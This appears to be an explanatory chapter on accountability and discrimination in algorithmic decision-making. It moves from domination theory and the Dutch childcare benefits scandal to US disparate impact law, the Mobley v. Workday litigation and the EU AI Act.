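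Suppose Ruth wants a loan. She depends on the bank to approve it, which gives the bank power over her. The bank relies on a model whose behaviour reflects its developers' choices, so she depends on them as well. If the model learns its own rules in a form that nobody can easily read, it is hard to establish whose decision led to a refusal, and so hard to hold anyone to account. On this argument, such power without accountability is domination, or at least creates the potential for it.

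A group can hold power that no member has alone, as a company's board does, so the developers of such a system can dominate people even if dozens work on it and none has much influence. Maas's dissertation, *Freedom in the Digital Age*, traces developers' domination of the people their systems affect to three sources: who gets to make decisions, the technical limits of AI, and social structures that strengthen developers and weaken everyone else.

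This focuses heavily on developers. If the bank bought its model, the developers can't refuse Ruth a loan, while the bank can change the threshold, ignore the score or cancel the contract. The developers have more power over her if the bank can't inspect or adjust the product, or if they also supply every other bank. A more useful question is who could reverse the decision or change the rule tomorrow, and whether Ruth can make them do so. By this test, opacity matters less than it first seems, because a bank can reverse a refusal it can't explain.

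Maas focuses on health care, finance, the courts and public administration because people need these services to exercise their basic liberties. For example, someone who doesn't get medical care may be unable to work. Earlier writing was mostly about online platforms, which people can at least sometimes leave, whereas someone applying for welfare can't apply to a different government instead.

Hamilton nevertheless finds domination on platforms. In one example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring browses in private mode to keep advertisements for rings from appearing on devices his partner can see. Like the slave, he changes his behaviour to avoid interference that hasn't happened. Hamilton also argues that the companies, and foreigners who use their platforms, can influence elections, while national governments struggle to regulate firms that operate across borders and change their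 products quickly. This second case is much more serious, because voters have no defence comparable to private browsing when a company changes which news they see.

In *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, Naudts (2024) applies Young's ideas to the same systems and raises a broader worry about the power to decide what data to collect, how to sort people and what happens to them as a result. Airport body scanners built around a fixed idea of male and female bodies have wrongly marked transgender passengers as security threats. Those passengers face an invasive search by default and had no say in the categories. Naudts also writes that people who need public help may have to give up their privacy to get it.

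Naudts warns against using Young's terms for every disadvantage, though. Oppression happens to social groups with a history of disadvantage. A model may create a new group, such as people with irregular incomes and three previous addresses, and treat its members unjustifiably. They have a complaint, but Naudts would not call their treatment oppression.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The best-known test of these ideas comes from the Netherlands. Since 2005 the Dutch government has paid parents a childcare allowance in advance, with the largest amounts going to families with the lowest incomes. Over many years the tax authority, which runs the scheme, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back money they had already spent on childcare. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

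The algorithm in this scandal did less than people often suggest. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, the tax authority used a model that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and combined several dozen indicators. The model picked out suspect applications, which staff then checked by hand, sometimes asking for more documents. In Amnesty International's harsher account, *Xenophobic machines* (2021), parents whom the model selected had their benefits suspended while officials investigated them.

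One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty concluded that applicants without it received higher risk scores (Dutch News, 2021). The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use of nationality had been discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Its chairman said that "the whole system was set up and used in a discriminatory manner" (Associated Press, *Dutch watchdog*, 2020).

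The same news report says that officials targeted people for holding two nationalities. This is a separate charge, and the government disputes part of it. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government said that caseworkers could see a second nationality on their screens, but that the regulator had not found that they used it to select people. The 2020 inquiry doesn't help settle the dispute, because risk profiles and nationality were outside its remit.

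What ruined families was what officials did after a check. If they found a missing signature, or a parent had not paid the whole of the required personal contribution, they reclaimed the entire year's allowance. The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) reports that this could be about €30,000 a year, for several years. (The commission advises European governments on constitutional law.)

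No statute clearly required this "all or nothing" rule. In 2009 the state's lawyer advised the tax authority that it could reduce an allowance in proportion to the problem and should look at each case individually, but also called the strict option "arguable", and the authority chose the strict option. Some parents won in the lower courts, but the authority appealed, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld its approach until October 2019.

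Officials could also decide that a parent had acted with malice or gross negligence. A parent with that label could not get an affordable repayment plan and had to repay the full debt in 24 monthly instalments, or €1,250 a month on a debt of €30,000. Those who couldn't pay risked losing their cars or homes. Between 2012 and 2019, some 25,000 to 35,000 people received the label. In 94% of cases it was unjustified, because officials had no clear evidence, hadn't properly recorded the reason, or hadn't told the parents what it was. A missing record doesn't prove, however, that every one of these parents was blameless.

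A separate anti-fraud team, set up in 2013, investigated childcare providers and did not need a risk score to find suspects. Officials stopped the allowances of all the parents at a provider before looking at any parent individually. They assumed, without data, that 80% of these parents were in the wrong. The National Ombudsman investigated one such case, involving 232 families, in which the team had found no evidence of fraud by the provider.

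The authority received €25 million for extra checks but had to recoup that sum every year by finding allowances it could reduce. When parliament created the system, the Council of State's advisers recommended a clause allowing exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet left it out, in effect arguing that the benefits office should apply the rules mechanically.

Removing citizenship from its model would have been worthwhile, because the tax authority would have stopped singling out foreigners in one kind of check. But a Dutch parent whose application it checked at random would still have lost a year's allowance over a signature, and the 232 families who used the same provider would have been no better off.

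The victims are hard to count. The government at first expected several thousand, but 44,000 people eventually received compensation, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The newspaper NRC's sources say that at least 20,000 of them were not victims, because the authority had written to them before stopping their payments, which gave them a chance to respond. If the sources are right, at most 24,000 were victims. The ministry says it can't tell without reassessing every file. Neither the 44,000 nor the 24,000 measures how many people the model selected.

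The scandal fits Pettit's conditions closely. Parents depended on the allowance to go to work, and had usually spent it by the time anyone checked. The authority could stop payments and seize property. Parents had almost no way to restrain it, because its decisions were unclear, it handled objections slowly, and officials could take part in reviewing their own decisions. Complaints went to a call centre, and from 2013 staff apparently had instructions not to help the parents concerned.

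The idea of domination also covers people who aren't counted as victims. About 15% of parents faced high repayment demands. The others, like the slave with the kind master, were lucky but not secure, because they depended on the same officials under the same rule, and a lost receipt could have put any of them in the same position.

### Equal errors and unequal power

A system can pass a fairness test and still dominate the people it scores. Suppose a welfare office uses a model to look for fraud. The model wrongly flags 10% of blameless migrants and 10% of other blameless applicants, and it misses the same share of fraudulent applicants in both groups. The office immediately stops payments to anyone the model flags, gives no reasons and hears no appeals, and its director can change the threshold for flagging whenever she likes.

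The second office's model spreads its errors less evenly. But the office has to give reasons and keep paying until an independent tribunal has ruled, and the tribunal can order changes to the model. Suppose three-quarters of the people the model wrongly flags win their cases.

| Share of blameless applicants | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Migrants wrongly flagged | 10% | 12% |
| Others wrongly flagged | 10% | 8% |
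| Migrants who wrongly lose benefits | 10% | 3% |
| Others who wrongly lose benefits | 10% | 2% |

Applicants have far more control over the second office's decisions, even though only the first office satisfies equalized odds. The lower numbers in the last two rows don't explain this difference. If the first office's director personally reversed three-quarters of the wrong flags out of pity, only 2.5% of each group would wrongly lose their benefits, but applicants would still depend on her mood.

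Migrants at the second office can still complain that its model is unfair to them, and appeals could make the unfairness worse. If the forms are only in Dutch and a quarter of wrongly flagged migrants win an appeal, 9% of blameless migrants will lose their benefits, compared with 2% of other blameless applicants. Migrants would then be four and a half times as likely to lose benefits wrongly, although the model wrongly flagged them only one and a half times as often. A right of appeal therefore reduces domination mainly for people who can use it, so an office that offers one should measure who uses it.

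### Would a fixed rule leave people freer?

Sparks and Jayaram think that government by algorithm could reduce domination. An official with discretion can favour one applicant over another for no reason, and may be harsher when tired, hungry or offended. An algorithm applies the same rule to everyone. The worry about discretion is real, since Kentucky's judges responded so differently to the same bail recommendation.

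The Dutch scandal supports part of this argument. Officials labelled parents as malicious without recording why, and a published rule listing the evidence needed would have protected many parents. But "all or nothing" was also a rule, and the authority applied it rigidly. It stopped caseworkers from overlooking a missing signature as well as from favouring their friends.

A fixed rule moves discretion from the people who apply it to the people who write it. This makes citizens freer if they have more control over those who write the rule than over those who apply it. They may well have more control if a parliament debates the rule in public, but probably don't if a few officials choose it after private legal advice. Sparks and Jayaram accept a similar condition. In their example of a bank that uses an algorithm to grant loans, customers must be able to challenge the decisions. Otherwise,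 the algorithm may just carry out the will of whoever created it.

The argument also works better for some kinds of software than others. Kentucky's points system was a short list of facts that a defendant could read and check. A model that keeps learning from new cases isn't a fixed rule in this sense, because it can treat identical applications differently from one year to the next without anyone deciding that it should.

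Another objection is that the concept of domination is too broad. Patients depend on surgeons, who know far more than they do and can do them great harm. If that counts as domination, calling a relationship domination is no longer a criticism of it.

Republicans can answer that patients have other ways to control surgeons. They can get a second opinion or sue, and a licensing body can end a surgeon's career. None of this requires a patient to understand surgery. Likewise, people don't need to be developers to control AI systems, and it would be unrealistic to expect everyone with a credit score to become one.

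The answer works, but it shows that domination is a less precise idea than its definition suggests. No check on a surgeon is perfect, so some domination always remains, and the theory has no threshold for how much is acceptable. The theory is more useful for comparing cases. We can say with some confidence that Dutch parents had less control over the tax authority than patients have over surgeons, and we can identify the protections the parents lacked.

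### Explanation and appeal

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on the value of what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to know how an institution makes decisions so they can plan around its rules, and why it decided against them so they can object to a mistake or an injustice. A Dutch parent who learned that the problem was a missing signature in March could have sent the signature. A letter that gave only a risk score and a threshold, though accurate, would not have told the parent what to correct.

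Maas agrees that accountability probably requires explanation but denies that explanation is enough. If a dictator always explains when, how and why he will interfere with his subjects, they can plan better than the subjects of a secretive dictator, but they still can't stop him. Similarly, with a clear letter about the "all or nothing" rule, parents would have known why they owed €30,000, but they would still have owed it.

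People seem to notice the difference between having an algorithm explained to them and being able to overrule it. Wielinga and Buijsman describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Participants did not think the algorithm fairer after it was explained, but they did after they could try out other divisions, discuss them and overrule it, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. They may have valued being heard, or they may have found that the algorithm's division was hard to improve on.

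An appeal gives people some power that an explanation doesn't, but it may do little to win their trust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting longer, such as eight weeks, for a human to decide a welfare claim and getting a faster decision from AI with a 5 to 30% higher risk of wrongful rejection. People who received benefits were more reluctant to choose AI than people who didn't. Those who didn't receive benefits overestimated how willing recipients would be to choose AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

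Telling some British participants that they could appeal against the AI's decision to a human administrator raised their trust only slightly. Appeals may still be useful, because trusting a system is different from having control over it. People may trust an agency that doesn't deserve it, and a claimant may have good reason to doubt an appeal that is only described in a survey question. But the result suggests that a government can't expect to make an unpopular system acceptable just by mentioning appeals in its letters to claimants.

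The experience of Dutch parents who appealed suggests what a right of appeal has to include. The authority kept collecting debts while parents argued their cases, and it apparently withheld its general instructions from the files it gave the courts. Most importantly, the Council of State accepted the rule itself, so parents could win only by showing that they had made no mistake. In October 2019 the Council began to ask whether the demand was proportionate to the mistake, and parents who had made one finally had an argument that could succeed.

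### Audit and democratic control

Appeals also depend on people knowing that something has gone wrong. A parent without Dutch citizenship saw only her own letters, so she could not have discovered that the model had given her a higher score because she was not a citizen. An outside auditor with access to everyone's records can find such a pattern, as the data protection authority did. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing data on applicants' dual nationality, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

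But the finding about the model came almost two years after the period it covered ended. An agency may also do nothing if its auditors can't compel it to act. In 2017 the Ombudsman recommended compensation for the families in the case it had investigated, but the authority left parents to apply for damages themselves instead of offering it. An audit by the agency's own staff would be weaker still, because they answer to the people whose power they are supposed to check.

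Wielinga and Buijsman go further and argue that the people whose actions a system shapes should govern its development and use. They think that listening to those affected is part of treating them as equals, whatever the results. It might also produce better systems, but if that were the whole justification, a government could stop consulting people as soon as experts did well enough without them.

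Consultation alone doesn't achieve this. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients called for an end to Smart Check, but the city piloted it anyway. Maas therefore wants participation to have "teeth", meaning legal rights that force developers and agencies to act on what people tell them.

Majority rule is not enough to prevent domination either. The Netherlands was a democracy throughout the scandal, and its elected parliament passed the law without the hardship clause. A second parliamentary inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), concluded that members of parliament and journalists had driven the harsh policy on fraud. It blamed the courts as well as the cabinet and parliament. Parents on low incomes were a small share of the electorate, and voters angry about fraud had no reason to fear the benefits office. Hamilton argues more generally that a democratic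 community's moral standards can violate some members' liberty.

Parents would have needed protections that didn't depend on their popularity. The second inquiry recommended testing laws against the constitution before and after parliament passes them, giving people a right to personal contact with the government, improving legal aid, and increasing the data protection authority's budget. It warned that the same thing "could happen again tomorrow". In its annual report for 2023, the data protection authority said government agencies still widely used ill-considered algorithms that discriminate, and that "very little has changed", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024).

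## When is algorithmic discrimination illegal, and how is it proved?

The Dutch data protection authority could inspect the tax authority's system before ruling that its use of nationality was discriminatory, but a job applicant rejected by software usually has only the rejection email. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that few lawsuits have been filed over AI hiring tools. Experts suggest that many applicants don't know when an employer has used AI, and that suing over new technology is complicated.

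US law offers an applicant two routes, disparate treatment and disparate impact, which roughly correspond to direct and indirect discrimination.

### What each side has to show

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Other federal laws cover disability and, for people aged 40 and over, age.

A disparate treatment claim requires intent, though not hostility. An employer that rejects women because it expects them to leave sooner is intentionally treating them differently, even if women do leave sooner on average. Few employers admit to this, so courts often use a test that the Supreme Court set out in 1973. The applicant must first show that she belongs to a protected group and was qualified, and that the employer rejected her and kept looking. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for rejecting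 her, and the applicant must prove that this reason is a pretext.

Software makes a pretext hard to prove, because "her score was too low" may be the employer's real reason. If the model learned to mark down graduates of women's colleges and nobody at the company knew, nobody had the intent that the law requires. An employer that deliberately used the colleges to exclude women would have that intent.

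Disparate impact doesn't depend on intent. The Supreme Court recognized it in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high-school diploma and certain test scores for jobs that people without them were doing well. Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. A case proceeds as follows:

1. The applicant identifies a specific practice and shows that it causes a significant disparity.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
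3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet the employer's needs with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Suppose a delivery company uses a model to predict how long applicants will stay, and interviews 30% of white applicants and 22% of Black applicants. The company shows that people with high scores stay longer and that replacing drivers is expensive. The applicants' expert then finds that the model predicts just as well without commuting distance, and that removing it would raise the interview rate for Black applicants to 28%. If the company refuses to change the model, the applicants have a strong case.

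The employer's defence depends heavily on what the model is trained to predict. An employer can easily defend a model that accurately predicts safe driving, even if past injustice explains why some groups have had less practice. It is much harder to defend a model that predicts whom recruiters used to hire, because resembling earlier recruits isn't part of the job. The last step gives legal force to Hellman's advice to look for features that exclude fewer people, but applicants can rarely find such features without the company's data.

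### The four-fifths rule

Guidelines that US agencies adopted in 1978 provide a rule of thumb for how large a disparity has to be. If a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact.

| | Applicants | Interviewed | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Black | 500 | 110 | 22% |

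The delivery company's ratio is 22/30, or 73%, so it fails. To pass, it would need to interview at least 24% of Black applicants, which is ten more people. Failing doesn't make the practice illegal, because the company can still justify it.

Like statistical parity, the rule compares only the shares selected, but it is more lenient because it allows a gap of up to a fifth.

The ratio can be misleading. If a small firm interviews five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 60%, but chance could easily explain it. A high ratio can also hide a real difference. Callback rates of 22% and 20% give a ratio of 91%. Gao and colleagues found a gap of about that size in GPT-3.5, and across 24,000 pairs it was far too large to be due to chance. The guidelines allow for both problems, and courts usually consider statistical significance as well. The ratio also depends on whether we count successes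 or failures. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a test, the ratio of pass rates is 92%, but women fail five times as often.

### When correcting a disparity is itself unlawful

Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to close a gap between groups. It is less clear whether a score that software computes from a résumé counts as a "test". Even if it doesn't, the delivery company would be open to a disparate treatment claim if it lowered the threshold for Black applicants alone to interview ten more of them.

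An employer that tries to avoid liability for disparate impact can become liable for disparate treatment, as New Haven did in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2009. The city gave firefighters an exam for promotion. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was about 54% of the white rate. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. Firefighters who had done well sued it for disparate treatment and won. The court held that an employer can't take such a step because of race unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and that failing the four-fifths test was not enough.

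The court left employers free to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by choosing a better label or dropping an unnecessary feature than by changing the scores afterwards. The risk of reweighting the training data by race falls in between, because the developer uses race to build the model but applies the same model to everyone. Public bodies must also satisfy the Constitution, under which courts seldom accept different treatment by race. A criminal court that detained white defendants above one COMPAS score and Black defendants above another would almost certainly be breaking the law.

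### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on hiring software began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression and a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software, and that all of them turned him down. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. Another, he says, had requirements that matched those of a job he was already doing for the same company on contract. He alleges that Workday's tools learned from biased data, and that personality tests on its platform screen out people with mental health conditions.

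Workday denies this. It says that its software considers only qualifications and that its customers make the decisions. It also argued that Title VII didn't apply to it, because the law regulates employers and employment agencies, not software vendors.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* in July 2024. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated to it the job of rejecting applicants. A spreadsheet company would not become an agent just because an employer used its product to filter out everyone over 40, since the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin also described a vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without telling the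 employers. If vendors were exempt, nobody would be liable for that intentional discrimination, because the employers wouldn't know about it.

The ruling went against Mobley on two points. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, leaving the disparate impact claim. She also held that Workday wasn't an employment agency, because it screens applicants but doesn't find them.

A ruling on a motion to dismiss decides very little about the facts. Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls such a motion a legal "So what?" because the defendant argues that the claim would fail even if everything in the complaint were true. Judge Lin accepted that more than 100 rejections across many industries made bias a plausible explanation, but they would be much weaker as proof. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring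 Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, cites testimony that people submitted over 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made over 27 million offers, or about 7.6 per 100 applications. At that rate, about one person in 2,700 who sent 100 applications would get no offer by chance. At 3 offers per 100, about one in 21 would get none. Failing every initial screening would be rarer, since employers interview more people than they hire, but only a comparison between groups could show a disparity.

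### The age claim and the rulings of 2026

In May 2025 Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a nationwide collective action, which people must opt into. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) described the proposed group as people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and been denied employment recommendations. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a low standard. The court asked whether he had sufficiently alleged a single policy affecting everyone, not whether that policy was discriminatory.

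Workday argues that the age statute protects only employees, not applicants, from disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal before the case was over, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The answer will matter beyond Workday, since Bone and colleagues found that all ten post-trained language models they tested favoured younger candidates.

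On 22 June 2026, Lin denied most of another Workday motion to dismiss, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. California's anti-discrimination law can apply even to applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. One plaintiff can also pursue a claim that the software infers illness from proxies such as medical leave. Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiff had added it without permission.

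The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent much larger classes. Workday opposed the request in November and also asked the court to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments. The case concerns three features that two companies built and trained on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective. It also says the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't.

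If success rates were really the same at both sets of employers, it would be hard to blame the software. But most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence, so similar stories from a few plaintiffs prove little. The plaintiffs' age claim has a more serious problem because, according to Workday, their expert did not analyse age, which is missing from the data they obtained. The court will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

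### The federal retreat and the states

The US government now opposes disparate-impact liability. An executive order of April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate it "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to give its enforcement low priority. According to *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), a federal memorandum argued in June 2026 that enforcing disparate impact contradicts Title VII.

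The two routes can conflict, as *Ricci* showed. An employer that fears a disparate impact suit has a reason to track its results by race, but acting on them may be disparate treatment. Still, the 1991 amendment wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so it is hard to argue that the doctrine contradicts the statute. A president can tell agencies not to bring such cases but can't repeal the law, so applicants like Mobley can still sue. They do lose the help of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII. It filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024, and it can demand records from employers before anyone goes to court.

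Several states have moved the other way. California's regulations on automated decisions at work, in effect since October 2025, require employers to keep the related data for four years. They also make an employer's testing for bias, or failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois law has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group, such as a racial group. In Connecticut, a law has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, as Mills reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

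In 2024 Colorado passed the most ambitious state law, which required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in lending, housing and health care as well as jobs. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 while they argued over how to rewrite it, and a federal executive order of December 2025 singled it out for criticism. Its text and start date may have changed again, so both are worth checking before relying on it.

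New York City has had a narrower law in force since 2023. An employer that relies heavily on software to screen candidates must commission an independent audit every year, publish the selection ratios by sex and race, and notify candidates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool with a ratio of 50% complies as long as the employer publishes it. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. Fines can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, but enforcement has been weak. The city found one violation among 32 companies, and when the state comptroller's auditors re-examined the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations.

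### Indirect discrimination and the AI Act

European Union law treats a neutral rule as indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The employer's defence is similar to business necessity, but a European court considers less harmful alternatives as part of deciding whether the rule is necessary, not as a separate step. EU law has no four-fifths rule. It forbids racial discrimination in jobs, housing and services, but its protections against discrimination based on age, religion, disability or sexual orientation mainly cover employment. If Ruth's bank were in the EU and penalized older borrowers, she would have to rely on national law.

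Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. In a 1989 case about the Danish company Danfoss, the EU's Court of Justice held that if women earn less on average under a pay system that nobody outside management can understand, the employer must prove that the system is fair. A claimant could make the same argument about a model that the employer can't explain, though she would still need figures showing that women did worse.

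The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead places duties on companies before anyone sues. It classifies many systems for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing as high-risk. Providers of these systems must manage risks, document how the system works, make human oversight possible and examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. The Act doesn't specify which measure of fairness a system must meet, so a provider could satisfy these duties using either side's definition of fairness in the COMPAS dispute.

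European privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, health and religion, which developers need to compare groups. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and other data, including artificial data, wouldn't be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. Sex and age don't count as sensitive data, so providers can check for bias by sex or age under ordinary privacy rules.

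The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Discrimination law applies in the meantime, but claimants will have to wait for the testing and documentation that might help them use it.

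### What a claimant can find out

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. The Workday plaintiffs asked for the company's own bias tests and its customers' applicant data, and a judge refused both requests on 29 May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the reasons in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. The test results were confidential because Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the tests to give legal advice. The applicant data belonged to the customers, and Workday had no right to demand it, although some customers had already told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

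The judge did order Workday to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, because it uses the same tools for its hiring. Those reports can suggest that Workday knew of a disparity, but they can't show how the software treated millions of applicants elsewhere. The decision also gives companies a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers. California's regulations, by contrast, encourage disclosure, since an employer that wants credit for its testing will probably have to reveal the results.

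In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in January 2026, two job applicants are trying to make these systems more transparent without having to prove discrimination. Eightfold's software ranks candidates for large employers, and it allegedly labels some of them "team player" or "introvert" before any human sees the application, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). The plaintiffs argue that these assessments are consumer reports, like credit reports. If so, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 (FCRA) would require employers to tell applicants about the reports, get their consent, and give them a copy and a chance to correct mistakes before rejecting them. The plaintiffs also accuse Eightfold of collecting data from social media, which the company denies, according to Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA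 Violations* (2026). A win for the plaintiffs would help applicants find errors in their reports, but a ranking based on accurate reports could still be discriminatory.

Europeans can already demand some of this information under privacy law. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a system used their data to reach its result, and that giving them only a formula isn't enough. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose.

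Employers have more freedom to withhold information about other candidates. Galina Meister, an engineer of Russian origin, applied twice for the same job in Germany and received no interview or explanation. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that she had no right to know whom the company had hired, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination.

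Matched applications like those that Kline, Rose and Walters sent can reveal a disparity without access to anyone's files. But testing one employer takes a great many applications, and the results don't show whether the software or a recruiter caused the disparity. A plaintiff bringing a disparate impact claim against a vendor has to show that the software caused it.
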